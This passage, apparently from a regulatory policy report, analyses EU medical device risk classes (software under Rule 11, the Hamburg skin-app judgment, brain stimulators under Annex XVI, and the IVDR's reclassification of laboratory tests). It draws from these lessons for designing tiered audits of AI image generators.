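Oversight is a good criterion when a doctor reviews every result. But COCIR's definition also counts a professional who is "on the loop", meaning someone who monitors the software's performance over time, perhaps on a dashboard that tracks its accuracy, without confirming each output. A melanoma app could then drop from class III to IIa even though no doctor ever looks at a given patient's mole. The dashboard might show that the app has become less accurate overall, but it would not help a patient whom the app has just falsely reassured. COCIR says that oversight must be real and effective, so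 an authority could reject such an arrangement. It would be safer to limit the lower class to software whose results a professional reviews before the patient acts.

A similar test could be used for image generators, but human review would justify a lower audit tier only if the reviewer had some duty to the people the picture could harm and lost something by ignoring that duty. A doctor is a useful check on medical software because he or she wants the diagnosis to be right and has duties to the patient. A newspaper's picture editor can check each generated illustration before publication, while the user of a public chatbot can post a picture at once. Someone who makes a fake sexual picture of a classmate also reviews the results, but does so to pick the most convincing one.

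### One skin program in three settings

The table compares the schemes. The column for the Commission's draft follows its apparent intention, not COCIR's reading.

| Patient's situation | What the output does | IMDRF category (IV is highest) | Present class, under MDCG guidance | Commission's draft | COCIR, without / with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | III | III / IIa |
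| Critical | Drives care | III | IIb | IIb | III / IIa |
| Critical | Informs care | II | IIa | IIa | III / IIa |
| Serious | Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIb | IIb / IIa |
| Serious | Drives care | II | IIa | IIa | IIb / IIa |
| Serious | Informs care | I | IIa | IIa | IIb / IIa |
| Non-serious | Treats or diagnoses | II | IIa | IIa | I / I |
| Non-serious | Drives care | I | IIa | I | I / I |
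| Non-serious | Informs care | I | IIa | I | I / I |

COCIR's scheme is more lenient for some software but stricter for other software. An app that informs lay people about a critical condition would move up from class IIa to class III. The largest reductions are for software that professionals use. For example, a program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans for hospital doctors would drop from class III to class IIa.

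Suppose a company has trained a program to recognise skin lesions in photographs and offers it in three settings. At home, people photograph a mole and the program reports whether it is probably a melanoma. In a clinic, a dermatologist sees the program's melanoma score before deciding whether to take a tissue sample. On an online chemist's website, customers use it to identify acne and other minor complaints. The classes below rest on COCIR's assumption that a possible melanoma is a critical situation.

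| Scheme | At home | In the clinic | On the chemist's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present Rule 11, under MDCG guidance | III | IIb | IIa |
| Commission's draft, apparent intention | III | IIb | IIa |
| Commission's draft, read word for word | III | III | IIa |
| COCIR's main proposal | III | IIa | I |
| COCIR's fallback, without class III | IIb | IIa | I |

The network and its weights could be identical in all three columns. The columns differ in the condition the user is worried about and in whether a doctor sees the result. Device law therefore already classifies the same software differently depending on its setting, as a tiered audit of image generators would have to do.

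The classification in this example is also open to dispute. An assessor might call a suspected melanoma in the clinic serious rather than critical, because melanoma usually develops over weeks or months and doctors can often cure it if they find it early. The clinic tool would then be in class IIa under the present guidance. COCIR's own examples raise similar doubts. It treats unsupervised apps that calculate insulin doses for patients as software for a serious situation, and so puts them in class IIb, but an insulin overdose can kill.

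Some customers will use the chemist's website to check a mole, regardless of the instructions, and the program may label it a harmless spot. Under COCIR's scheme, a notified body would inspect the home app closely but would not inspect the website at all, even though both could miss the same melanoma. The manufacturer would still have to consider such reasonably foreseeable misuse in its own safety work, because the general requirements apply to every class.

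### Choosing a class by choosing words

COCIR warns that the Commission's draft would let manufacturers influence their software's class by how they word its intended purpose. A company could write that its software "informs" care when it drives it. Two products with much the same function might then be in different classes because one company worded its purpose more carefully.

In the clinic, for example, describing the melanoma score as background information would lower the program from class IIb to IIa. COCIR is mainly concerned that entry to class I would depend on such wording. If the Commission's intention is as it appears, however, entry to class I never depends on whether a program drives or informs care. In non-serious situations, it depends on whether the program diagnoses a condition or helps somebody else to diagnose it. The chemist could therefore get its program into class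 I by calling it "an aid to identifying skin complaints". The weakness COCIR describes is real, but moving the words "drive" and "inform" would not fix it.

COCIR's own test is open to the same tactic. Whether a professional oversees the software would also depend on its intended use, so a manufacturer could write "for use under medical supervision" on an app that anyone can download. But this claim is easier to disprove, because an inspector can check who holds accounts, whether a doctor has to approve results and how the company advertises the product.

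Providers of image generators would face the same temptation. A company could describe its service as an entertainment tool to get a low audit tier, while its customers used it to make pictures for news sites or political campaigns. Auditors could use account records and sales contracts to check a claim about users, but they could hardly check a claim that the pictures are "only for inspiration".

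### What the industry wants and the case for strictness

COCIR's members would benefit from its proposal. Many of them sell equipment and software to hospitals, where a doctor normally reviews the results, so their products would rarely go above class IIa under Rule 11. This may explain why the proposal lowers the class so much when a professional oversees the software, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

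The association would prefer to have no class III for independent software, and says it included one in its main proposal as a compromise. In its fallback version, software for critical or serious situations is in class IIb without professional oversight and class IIa with it, and all other software is in class I. As evidence that class III is unnecessary, COCIR reports that the EU's device database, EUDAMED, contained only three class III software products. All three were for programming implanted nerve stimulators, so they were in class III because of the implants they control.

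This evidence is weak. There may be few class III products because independent software is never dangerous enough to belong in that class, but companies may also have avoided making such products, or worded the products' intended purposes to keep them in a lower class.

COCIR has two better arguments. First, a physical instrument that diagnosed melanoma or stroke would be no higher than class IIb under Rule 10, and it is hard to see why software should face stricter rules for the same diagnosis. Second, class III would normally require a clinical investigation, which follows patients who are using the product, but researchers can often test diagnostic software more reliably on a large archive of images with known diagnoses. A regulator could meet this second objection by keeping class III and changing the evidence it requires.

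There are also good reasons to classify software strictly. Software harm is usually indirect, as COCIR says, because somebody has to act on a wrong answer or fail to act, and this often makes it harder to notice. A patient whose melanoma an app has missed may not find out for months, and may never connect the delay with the app. One faulty update can reach every user on the same day. In class I, no outside body looks for such faults before or after sale, so the authorities depend on complaints about errors that users have trouble recognising.

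TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, has warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from inspections, so it has a commercial interest.

The case for strict inspection is much weaker for software that deals with minor conditions. COCIR's candidates for class I include software that predicts migraines. If such a program is wrong, its users will usually notice and suffer little, while the cost of certification might keep a small company from offering it. The Commission's draft and COCIR's alternative are both meant to relax inspection for at least some of these products. They differ mainly on software that doctors use for serious illness, and how strictly that software is inspected should depend on how carefully the doctors review its output.

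### The Hamburg skin app

The program in the example analyses photographs itself, but in 2024 a German court had to classify an app that only passed photographs on to a doctor. The fullest account of the case is *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, by the law firm CMS.

Patients used the app to send dermatologists pictures of a skin complaint and answers to a medical questionnaire. A dermatologist replied with a diagnosis and, where appropriate, suggestions for treatment and a prescription. DocCheck, a German website for health professionals, identifies the company behind the app as Dermanostic. The company had put the app in class I. A direct competitor argued that it belonged at least in class IIa and applied for an urgent injunction under competition law.

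The courts of first instance had disagreed. On 20 June 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for the competitor (case 3 U 3/24) and barred the company from offering the app for its stated purpose until it had a certificate for class IIa or higher.

The case depended on what it means to "provide" information under Rule 11. The company argued that its app only transmitted pictures and answers, without analysing or assessing them. The court found nothing in Rule 11 that required software to produce the information it provides. It thought that distinguishing "simple" from "qualified" provision would cause uncertainty. The doctors used what the app sent them to make diagnoses, and usually had no other information. The app also did slightly more than pass on messages, because a patient's answers determined which questions came next.

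The court did not accept that class IIa should be reserved for software that makes treatment clearly riskier than a visit to a doctor. It held that such a narrow reading would conflict with the MDR's aim of a high level of health protection. It also remarked that software that makes diagnoses itself already comes under Rule 10. This is doubtful, because the MDCG's guidance treats Rule 11 as the main rule for diagnostic software.

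The judgment drew criticism from the industry. Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2024), an association of digital health companies, pointed out that doctors have long based diagnoses partly on paper questionnaires, which need no certificate, and that collecting the same answers digitally could now be much harder. It also complained that the court had ignored whether the app was even a medical device. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy's blog, joked that telemedicine software in Hamburg might be in class I, class IIa or no class at all, depending on whom you ask.

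The court left open whether the app was a medical device because the company had presented it as one and the parties did not dispute this. CMS suspects that the company wanted the status to get payment from public health insurers and take part in tenders. A rival that described similar functions as a messaging service might have stayed outside device law. The wording of the purpose can therefore lower the software's class and, in borderline cases, determine whether it counts as a medical device at all.

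Taylor Wessing (2024), another law firm, expects significant consequences for telemedicine and other health apps. But the judgment came from urgent proceedings about a single product, and courts elsewhere may disagree. Neither reform proposal would clearly return the app to class I, because patients can send in pictures of any skin complaint, including a possible melanoma, and both proposals put software that informs a doctor about a serious disease in class IIa.

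The court's approach would be useful for classifying image generators. The court gave little weight to how much the software contributed and looked instead at how far the recipient relied on the result. The provider of an image generator may likewise say that its tool only carries out the user's request, but a picture editor or doctor who relies on the output can still be misled by it.

### Who settles a dispute about class

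The Hamburg case went to court because the ordinary dispute procedure, in Article 51(2) of the MDR, covers only disagreements between a manufacturer and a notified body. The manufacturer's home authority decides these disputes, but if the notified body is based in another member state, it must first consult the authority that designated that body. Its decisions are available to others only on request, so they do little to guide companies with similar products.

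Either the manufacturer or the notified body could start the Commission's proposed dispute procedure. If a dispute reached an expert panel, the authority would have to give the panel's opinion "utmost consideration" but would still make the decision itself.

This would help settle whether a product belongs in class IIa or IIb. It would help less at the boundary of class I, because a manufacturer that classifies its software as class I never has to engage a notified body that might disagree, so any objection has to come from someone else after the product is on sale.

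Even under the proposal, a national authority would first have to evaluate the product and conclude that its class is wrong. Authorities differ in how actively they do this. According to the OpenRegulatory blog, Hamburg was known as a German state where companies could still market class I software, which was probably impossible in Berlin. OpenRegulatory guessed that the reason was a lack of staff or expertise.

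In Germany, competitors can fill part of this gap because competition law lets them sue a rival that breaks market rules. A competitor understands the product and has a reason to watch it closely. But it will sue when doing so helps its business, and that may have little to do with the danger to patients.

If providers of image generators chose their own audit tiers, regulators would need a way for outsiders to challenge those choices. Rival providers could do so, as the competitor did in Hamburg. People who appear in harmful pictures have a stronger reason to object, but the Commission's two procedures for devices would be a poor model for them because neither gives patients a formal right to start a case.

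### Where the reform stands

Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, the day TÜV-Verband issued its warning. After the full Parliament votes, its negotiators must agree on a final text with the member states' governments. According to the French Sénat, the Commission was aiming for a political agreement by the end of 2026, with the support of the Cypriot and Irish presidencies of the Council. That target is only a few weeks after the committee vote. The present Rule 11 applies until a new law replaces it.

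The reform could also weaken the link between a device's class and the AI Act. The Commission wants to move the two device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Bitkom supports this as a way to avoid duplicate regulation, but warns that some medical AI could still be high-risk under Annex III because of how it is used. That annex includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

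TÜV-Verband objects to exempting medical devices from the AI Act. If the exemption passes, the device class will matter even more for medical AI, because manufacturers of most such software will face an outside inspection only if device law requires one.

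## Brain stimulators: the same hazard with and without a medical purpose

A company can usually keep a product outside device law by claiming no medical purpose for it. EU device law still covers a short list of products without a medical purpose, including headsets that pass an electric current through the skull and are marketed as improving concentration or well-being. These headsets are in class III, while similar equipment for treating patients is in class IIa or IIb.

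### Annex XVI

Annex XVI of the MDR lists six groups of products that device law covers even though they have no medical purpose. They are contact lenses and other items for the eye, products surgically inserted to change the body's shape, skin fillers, equipment for removing fat, lasers and similar equipment for treating skin or removing hair, and brain stimulators. Most have an aesthetic or well-being function, according to Citeline's *Commission Text Clarifying Timelines For Annex XVI Devices May Leave Companies Dazed*. They are listed because they work like medical devices and carry similar risks. For example, a coloured contact lens can injure an eye whether or not it corrects sight.

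Under MDCG guidance (2023), the manufacturer first checks whether the product is listed in Annex XVI and within the scope of the Commission's technical specifications for that group, and then works out its class. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove a clinical benefit, but must show that the product performs as intended and is safe. The MDR also sets a stricter risk limit for Annex XVI products than for medical devices. They must present either no risk at all or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection.

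The ordinary classification rules work well enough for a coloured lens because they depend on how an object touches the body, but they failed for powered equipment. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* (2022), Rules 9 and 10 cover powered devices for therapy and diagnosis, so they could not apply to products with neither purpose. Those products fell under Rule 13, which puts all remaining powered devices in class I. A manufacturer could therefore have sold a tattoo-removal laser or a brain stimulator for non-medical use without involving a notified body.

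In July 2022, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain asked for higher classes in six letters. The European Commission describes the letters as identical except for the signatures. It adopted the new classes on 1 December.

| Product without a medical purpose | Class under the ordinary rules | Class under the 2022 regulation | Similar equipment for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
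| Lasers and intense pulsed light, for hair removal only | I | IIa | IIa |
| Lasers and intense pulsed light for other skin treatment, such as tattoo removal | I | IIb | IIb |
| Equipment for removing fat | I | IIb | IIb |
| Brain stimulators | I | III | IIa or IIb |

The Commission justified the new class for the lasers and the fat-removal equipment partly by comparing them to medical equipment with similar functions and risks. It made no such comparison for brain stimulators, and doing so would have led to a lower class. Official guidance from 2021 puts stimulators for medical use in class IIa or IIb, according to *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* (Antal, Sack and colleagues, 2025).

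### The case for class III

The dispute concerns two nonsurgical techniques. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, an operator holds a coil against the head, and its magnetic pulses induce currents in the brain. In transcranial electrical stimulation, a weak current flows between electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use magnetic stimulation to treat depression and other conditions.

The European Commission reasoned that the stimulators' currents and fields penetrate the skull and modify the activity of neurons, even though the equipment stays outside the body. The changes can last a long time, and unintended effects may be difficult to reverse. The Commission lists possible side effects ranging from skin irritation and headaches to seizures and "atypical brain development".

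All of this would be equally true of a stimulator in a hospital. The European Ombudsman inquired into the decision, and its *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* records the Commission's reasons for treating the non-medical product more strictly. The Commission's representatives said that people can use these products without a health professional, so the Commission had to consider every possible risk carefully. They also cited the MDR's low tolerance of risk in products without a medical purpose.

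A patient with severe depression may sensibly accept headaches and a very small risk of a seizure for a chance of recovery. Someone who hopes to concentrate better has less to gain, which is a good reason to demand a lower risk. But it doesn't by itself show that a notified body must inspect the product more closely, since the MDR's limit on acceptable risk applies in every class. The absence of a clinician is a better argument for a higher class. A clinician can turn away a person with epilepsy, position the electrodes properly and stop the session if something goes wrong. At home, the design and the instructions have to prevent the same accidents, and a notified body can examine both.

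### What the researchers objected to

*European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation as class III medical devices* (Baeken, Arns and colleagues, 2023) sets out the position of the European Society for Brain Stimulation, a professional association of doctors, psychologists and neuroscientists. The society wanted regulation, and proposed class IIa for all stimulators that work from outside the skull. It objected to putting them in the same class as electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain. It argued that thirty years of research had found few adverse effects, most of them mild, and warned that class III would raise costs, delay research and eventually make treatment harder to get.

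The society's argument rests partly on the claim that class III devices are by definition invasive. That is wrong: the defibrillator on a station wall is in class III too. Its criticism of the evidence is much stronger, and Antal, Sack and colleagues later developed it in detail. They obtained the list of ten sources that the six member states had sent to the Commission. Five had nothing to do with brain stimulation. The other five were:

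- a 2014 article in a law journal, which argued for the same regulatory standards with and without a medical purpose;
- a policy paper by the same authors, restating that article for general readers;
- a 2013 experiment on repeated electrical stimulation in healthy young people, some of whom reported slight itching;
- a 2014 report that dealt mainly with ethics and recommended treating non-medical stimulators like therapeutic ones;
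- a 2018 survey of 227 Americans about using stimulation to improve children's abilities, which measured no side effects.

None of the ten sources makes a case for class III. Antal, Sack and colleagues also traced part of the Commission's list of side effects to a 2012 essay that was not among them. Its authors speculated that repeatedly stimulating the wrong area of a child's brain might lead to atypical development, and called for more research. The regulation lists this as a side effect that the products "may cause" according to the available scientific evidence. Antal, Sack and colleagues say that no one has reported such a case. They add that another listed side effect, increased metabolic consumption, is simply what happens when neurons become more active.

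Most observed effects are unpleasant rather than dangerous. Antal, Sack and colleagues put the risk of a seizure from magnetic stimulation below 0.03 per cent, with no report of permanent damage in current clinical practice. For electrical stimulation, they cite a study of 131 people that compared real current with a sham. Tingling was common in both groups, at 89 per cent with real current and 53 per cent with the sham. Pain (31 against 11 per cent) and headache (15 against 9 per cent) were less common. Some people have also suffered skin burns, mostly from badly prepared electrodes.

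Antal sits on the advisory board of PlatoScience, the Danish manufacturer whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, and she has received consulting fees from another company. But anyone can read the five sources and check her group's description of them.

The evidence is less reassuring about home use. Much of it comes from laboratories and clinics, where trained staff choose the participants and attach the electrodes. If bad preparation causes burns even there, people working from a leaflet will presumably burn themselves more often. Researchers had to stop one home-treatment trial early because the electrode design was unsuitable. Antal, Sack and colleagues themselves agree that risks may be harder to control when people without expertise use the equipment unsupervised.

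The Commission could have defended class III more carefully by arguing that the clinical investigation this class normally requires could produce the missing data on healthy people using stimulators by themselves. However, a rule for stimulators that lay people operate at home would have addressed this danger more directly. The 2022 regulation applies to every stimulator without a medical purpose, even one that only trained staff may operate, and leaves home treatment devices in their lower class.

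### The review of the evidence

The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, examined how the Commission reached its decision, not whether class III was correct. In November 2023 she found that the Commission had checked whether the sources supported the member states' request, but not whether they were up to date or whether other research contradicted them. Most of the sources dated from 2013 and 2014, so they hardly qualified as the "new scientific evidence" that can justify a reclassification. The Commission answered that it was not a scientific body and relied on national experts, and that the MDR does not define how new or strong the evidence must be.

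The public had little chance to correct the mistake. The Commission opened its draft for comment two weeks after the request, for four weeks during the summer holidays, and did not publish the list of sources. It received 21 responses. PlatoScience said that only four concerned brain stimulators, that all four were highly critical, and that the Commission changed nothing. The Commission suggested to the Ombudsman that low participation by experts who knew about a draft might indicate support for it, which is hard to accept when the few who did write about stimulators objected.

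PlatoScience complained that the Commission had described the risks as properties of the technology in any use, but it did not ask for a lower class. Notified bodies and ethics boards had already begun to cite these risks when assessing medical products and research. Antal, Sack and colleagues also report delays to research projects, although they acknowledge that the regulation does not directly govern studies outside the MDR. The class of a hospital's stimulator does not depend on the Commission's decision about wellness headsets, but an ethics board that reads about "atypical brain development" in an EU regulation may understandably hesitate.

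The Commission agreed to a review and gave the task to its Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks in March 2024. The Ombudsman closed the case the following month, recording that a solution had been achieved (European Ombudsman, *Commission agrees to Ombudsman proposal to verify evidence*, 2024). The committee's preliminary opinion was open for comment from 1 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Public consultation* summarises the opinion as finding strong evidence that both techniques are safe under professional supervision and the latest safety guidelines. It also reports limited information on non-medical use and concerns about people using do-it-yourself devices alone at home. The researchers were therefore largely right about the technology, but the Commission had reason to worry about the setting in which it was used. The Commission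 has promised to consider further action based on the committee's opinion.

None of these steps moved brain stimulators out of class III, and the European Commission's proposal of December 2025 does not appear to do so either. The proposal would keep the Annex XVI products under device law and clarify that the law also covers their accessories. The Commission's summary of products that would drop to a lower class includes reusable surgical instruments, accessories to powered implants, and software, but not brain stimulators.

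### A generator sold as entertainment

If providers' stated purposes determined audit tiers, an image generator sold as entertainment would probably be in the lowest tier. Annex XVI is a precedent for disregarding the stated purpose when the hazard comes from what the product can do. An electric current has the same effect on the brain whether the device is sold for treatment or for better concentration. Similarly, a realistic sexual picture of a real woman harms her whether the app that made it is sold as a game or as a professional editing tool.

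This reasoning doesn't cover harms that arise when someone relies on an image, so the deployment setting still matters. A synthetic chest scan is harmless on a hobbyist's screen but could mislead a doctor who mistakes it for a patient's scan. A sensible scheme would set a minimum tier for certain capabilities, however the provider describes the product, and raise it further for sensitive settings.

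The argument from benefit applies only partly to image generators. Entertainment may justify less risk than medical research does, but it includes satire and art, which a regulator should not treat as worthless. The case for looking past the stated purpose is still stronger for image generators than for brain stimulators, because the buyer of a headset chooses to take the risk, while the person in a fake picture usually hasn't agreed to anything.

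Somebody would have to write the list of capabilities, and Annex XVI shows how the wording of such a list can leave products out. Its entry for brain stimulators covers electrical currents and magnetic or electromagnetic fields. Antal, Sack and colleagues note that it omits newer techniques that use ultrasound or light. (Light is itself electromagnetic, so a manufacturer might have to argue that the entry doesn't cover a light-based device.) An ultrasound headset for healthy users can therefore fall outside device law even if it modifies the same neurons as an electrical one. The Commission may add groups to the annex, but only if they resemble medical devices already on the market.

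An entry for image generators should describe results rather than techniques, as the definition of a reclassified group does. It could read "makes realistic pictures of identifiable people", for example. The AI Act's new ban on sexual deepfakes already takes account of what a system can foreseeably produce. Listing a product should not require that a similar product with a sensitive purpose exists, because an app that undresses people in photographs has no respectable counterpart in a hospital or newsroom.

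A brain stimulator does one thing, and an engineer can measure its current. A general image generator might be capable of nearly everything on a longer list, which would put all such generators in the same high tier. Auditors could avoid this by testing what a hosted service produces with its filters on. They would have to test published weights without filters, since users can remove them, so the same base model could need a stricter audit as a download than as a service.

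The regulator would also have to state when each listed risk arises. Otherwise a hospital's ethics board might read that a base model can produce fake sexual pictures and reject a research tool built on it, even if the tool's users can only generate scans. A narrower entry, such as "when members of the public can upload photographs of real people", would give the board no reason to reject the tool.

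## Laboratory tests: what happened when most products moved to a higher class

The EU moved most laboratory and home tests to a higher class in a single law, the IVDR, whereas the Commission reclassified implants and brain stimulators a few product groups at a time. The IVDR raised the share of tests that need review by a notified body from about one in twelve to about four in five. The notified bodies could not handle the work in time, and the EU has twice extended the deadlines, which now fall between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029.

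### From two lists to four classes

A test examines blood, urine or tissue outside the body, so the main danger is a wrong result. If an HIV test misses an infection in donated blood, the patient who receives the blood may catch the virus.

Under the 1998 directive, a test needed outside assessment only if it was on one of two lists or people used it on themselves. List A included tests for HIV, hepatitis and the main blood groups. A notified body examined their design in full and checked the manufactured products. Tests on List B, which included blood glucose meters and chlamydia tests, had a lighter assessment. For other self-tests, the notified body looked only at matters related to self-testing. Manufacturers certified all other tests themselves.

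A new kind of test was on neither list, so it was not reviewed, however dangerous a mistake might be. In *The impact of the new European IVD-classification rules* (2018), van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues at RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, give the example of a test for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder.

The IVDR replaced the lists with seven rules based on the purpose of the test, the seriousness of the disease and the risk that it will spread. A test that no other rule covers is now in class B by default, which requires a notified body. This closes the gap for new tests, but it also applies the requirement to thousands of routine ones.

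As with other devices, the notified body samples technical files in the middle classes, B and C, and assesses every file in class D.

### How many tests moved

The usual figures of 8 and 80 per cent come from a European Commission proposal of October 2021. It used data from notified bodies and the trade association MedTech Europe, covering about 90 per cent of the market by revenue. Under the directive, about 3,300 of 40,000 tests (8 per cent) needed a notified body. Under the IVDR, the Commission expected that more than 24,000 of 31,000 (78 per cent) would need one. The second total is smaller because the industry expected to drop nearly 9,000 tests, so the percentage depends partly on the industry's forecast.

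RIVM's estimate avoids this problem. Van Drongelen and colleagues drew 1,000 random entries from the Dutch register of tests, excluded 54 that were unsuitable or lacked information, and classified the rest under the new rules. The share needing a notified body rose from 7 to 84 per cent. The register covers only manufacturers based in the Netherlands, and the researchers found some rules ambiguous. Even so, both methods show a very large change.

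| Class | Risk to the individual / to public health | Example | Share in the Dutch sample | Share in the Commission's 2021 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low / low | Blood collection tube | 16% | 23% |
| B | Moderate / low | Home pregnancy test | 52% | 48% |
| C | High / moderate | Chlamydia test | 31% | 25% |
| D | High / high | HIV test | 1.5% | 4% |

Class A tests need a notified body only if they are sterile, which is rare.

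### The shortage of notified bodies

The IVDR originally gave extra time only to tests that already had a notified body's certificate. Manufacturers of all other tests in classes B to D had to obtain their first certificate by 26 May 2022. Eight months before that date, the authorities had designated six notified bodies, in Germany, France and the Netherlands, compared with 22 under the directive, or 18 after the United Kingdom left the EU. About 95 per cent of the tests that needed a certificate did not have one. The pandemic had made matters worse, because travel restrictions prevented site visits and health authorities had more urgent work.

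New notified bodies could not start quickly. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the two device regulations puts the average time to designate one under the IVDR at 1,166 days, although the most recent designation took 686. The longest delays came while notified bodies corrected deficiencies and national authorities checked the corrections. By December 2025 there were 19 notified bodies under the IVDR and 51 under the MDR.

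The EU responded by extending the deadlines in 2022 and again in 2024. Tests already on the market can now stay there without a new certificate until the end of 2027 in class D, 2028 in class C, and 2029 in class B and for sterile products in class A, but only if the manufacturer meets certain conditions, such as applying to a notified body by a set date. New tests have had to meet the full rules since May 2022, so a company with a new test may wait for a certificate while a competitor sells an older test for the same disease that no outside body has examined. Some class B tests may stay on sale without outside examination until more than twelve years after the EU adopted the IVDR.

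Under either regulation, a manufacturer that needs certificates for both its quality system and its product usually waits 13 to 24 months. The European Commission found that notified bodies and manufacturers each account for about half of that time.

More recent figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed every notified body. Applications under the IVDR rose from 1,014 in March 2023 to 3,605 at the end of 2025. By then, notified bodies had issued 964 first-time product certificates. One certificate can cover many tests, so the number of certificates does not show what share of the market has moved. Ten of the 19 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished transferring their products, and none said that all had.

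The shortage of notified bodies no longer explains all of the delay. Seventeen of the 19 bodies were accepting new clients, and 14 said that manufacturers had asked to submit their technical files later than planned. The extensions may have encouraged this, since companies that waited for a later deadline have twice been given one.

Early progress was also less impressive than it looked. In a small survey of Dutch manufacturers, the national health inspectorate (IGJ, 2023) found that 92 of 269 tests were on sale under the new rules. Of these, 87 had been on the market before, and most were in class A, which ordinarily needs no notified body.

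### Costs and withdrawn tests

Manufacturers supplied the cost figures in the Commission's evaluation, and very few answered. Five reported an average of €1.2 million for their first quality-system certificate under the IVDR. One of them spent €5.5 million on a certificate covering several devices, and without that manufacturer the average falls to about €132,000. Eight manufacturers reported an average of about €90,000 for a first product certificate. These amounts are meant to include staff time and evidence as well as the notified body's fees.

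Manufacturers' cost estimates were higher than the few actual costs reported. Seven manufacturers that had completed recertification under the IVDR reported costs of between €54,000 and €88,000. A larger group that had not yet finished expected to pay about €143,000 for the quality system and €164,000 for products. The European Commission warns that the seven are not representative, so the difference does not prove that the others exaggerated. But companies decide whether to keep a test based on what they expect to pay, so a mistaken forecast can lead them to withdraw a useful product.

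The best-known figure for withdrawals is also a forecast. In 2021 the industry expected the number of tests on the market to fall by 22 per cent. Four years later, the Commission concluded that it could not credibly estimate how much the regulations had affected availability, because it had no reliable count of products from before the reform and the EU's device database was still incomplete.

Manufacturers' warnings give one partial measure of lost supply. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities before they stop supplying a device or test if this could put patients or public health at risk. The Commission had received 40 warnings when it wrote its evaluation, about a third of them for products with no alternative. This is far from a collapse in supply, but the duty does not cover tests that manufacturers can drop without such a risk. Many older tests can also still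 be sold under the extended deadlines, so the worst losses, if any, will probably come as those deadlines expire.

### The case for the stricter classes

The scandals that prompted the reform of device law involved PIP breast implants, certain metal-on-metal hip joints and meshes for pelvic surgery. They are good reasons to demand better clinical evidence and to supervise notified bodies more closely. None involved a laboratory test, so they do little to justify moving nearly 15,000 tests into class B.

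The better arguments for the IVDR concern tests directly. The old lists let dangerous new tests through, and a wrong result can harm people who never took the test. The European Commission also argued in 2021 that the pandemic had shown how important accurate tests are.

Notified bodies have some evidence that outside review is needed. In the Commission's survey, 71 per cent of them said that more than half of the clinical and performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. These reports are supposed to show that a product works. If companies submit poor reports when they know an expert will read them, reports that no expert reads are unlikely to be better. Notified bodies earn money from these reviews, though, and an incomplete report doesn't necessarily mean a bad test.

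The Commission also notes that no major safety crisis has occurred under the new regulations. This is weak evidence for stricter classes, because many older products are still on sale under the transitional rules.

The strictness was sometimes misplaced because the EU had copied so much from the MDR. The European Commission reports that 80 to 85 per cent of the provisions in the two regulations are the same or similar. A sterile class I device needs outside checks because it touches the patient and could cause an infection. A sterile class A test product needs the same checks, although its sterility only keeps the chemicals stable. Studies of new tests can also face demanding rules meant for surgery because someone has to draw blood. Anyone who adapts the device classes for image generators could make the same mistake by keeping requirements that no longer have a reason.

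### How many products a tier can hold

A higher tier protects people only if there are enough competent auditors to inspect the products in it. The IVDR required about seven times as many tests as before to go through a notified body, and it set manufacturers a deadline regardless of how many notified bodies were ready. As the deadline approached, the EU let tests stay on sale without the new inspections so that hospitals would not lose ones they needed. This was sensible, but it meant that the higher classes had little practical effect.

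The number of notified bodies overstates the capacity, because authorities designate each one to assess only certain kinds of product. Across both regulations, 55 per cent of refused applications failed because the product was outside the notified body's scope. According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, only about a quarter of notified bodies' staff work on tests, and most of those also work on other devices.

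A narrower reform would have been easier to carry out. If the EU had left class B to the manufacturers, about 9,400 tests would have needed a notified body, nearly three times as many as before. Routine tests would have had no outside check, but most of them have had none so far. The EU could have added class B once the notified bodies had dealt with classes C and D. The staggered deadlines now follow much the same order, but only because the original plan failed. The supply of auditors would also limit audits of image generators, so a regulator should count the available auditors before deciding how many products belong in the top tiers.

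### Tests that hospitals make for themselves

Hospital laboratories often develop their own tests, especially for rare diseases or new infections for which no company sells one. Article 5(5) of the IVDR exempts these in-house tests from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body, whatever their class. They must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must satisfy several conditions:

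- It uses the test only within the institution and doesn't transfer it to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under a quality management system, in a laboratory that meets the international standard for medical laboratories or equivalent national rules.
- It justifies why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs. This condition applies only from the end of 2030.
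- It publishes a declaration about the test, answers questions from the authorities, and corrects faults that emerge in use.

For class D tests, the hospital must also keep detailed records of the design, production and performance.

The rule for tests that hospitals make themselves is the clearest case in device law of duties that depend on deployment setting. A hospital that makes a test for a rare infection and uses it on its own patients needs no certificate from a notified body, but it would need one to sell the identical test to another hospital. A wrong result would be just as harmful in either place, but staff at the hospital that made the test know how it works, can compare its results with what happens to the patients, and can stop using it the same day.

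According to a study that the European Commission cites, 47 per cent of the laboratory tests at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, were in-house and so fell under the exemption, but nearly 98 per cent of the laboratory's results came from commercial tests certified for the EU market. Nobody knows whether other hospitals are similar, because the EU keeps no register of in-house tests.

Many hospitals consider even the lighter duties too heavy. In the Commission's consultation, 72 of the 124 respondents who addressed the subject complained about the paperwork, the validation or the need to show that no equivalent test exists. Participants at a workshop estimated, without a count, that hospitals would give up 75 per cent of their in-house tests.

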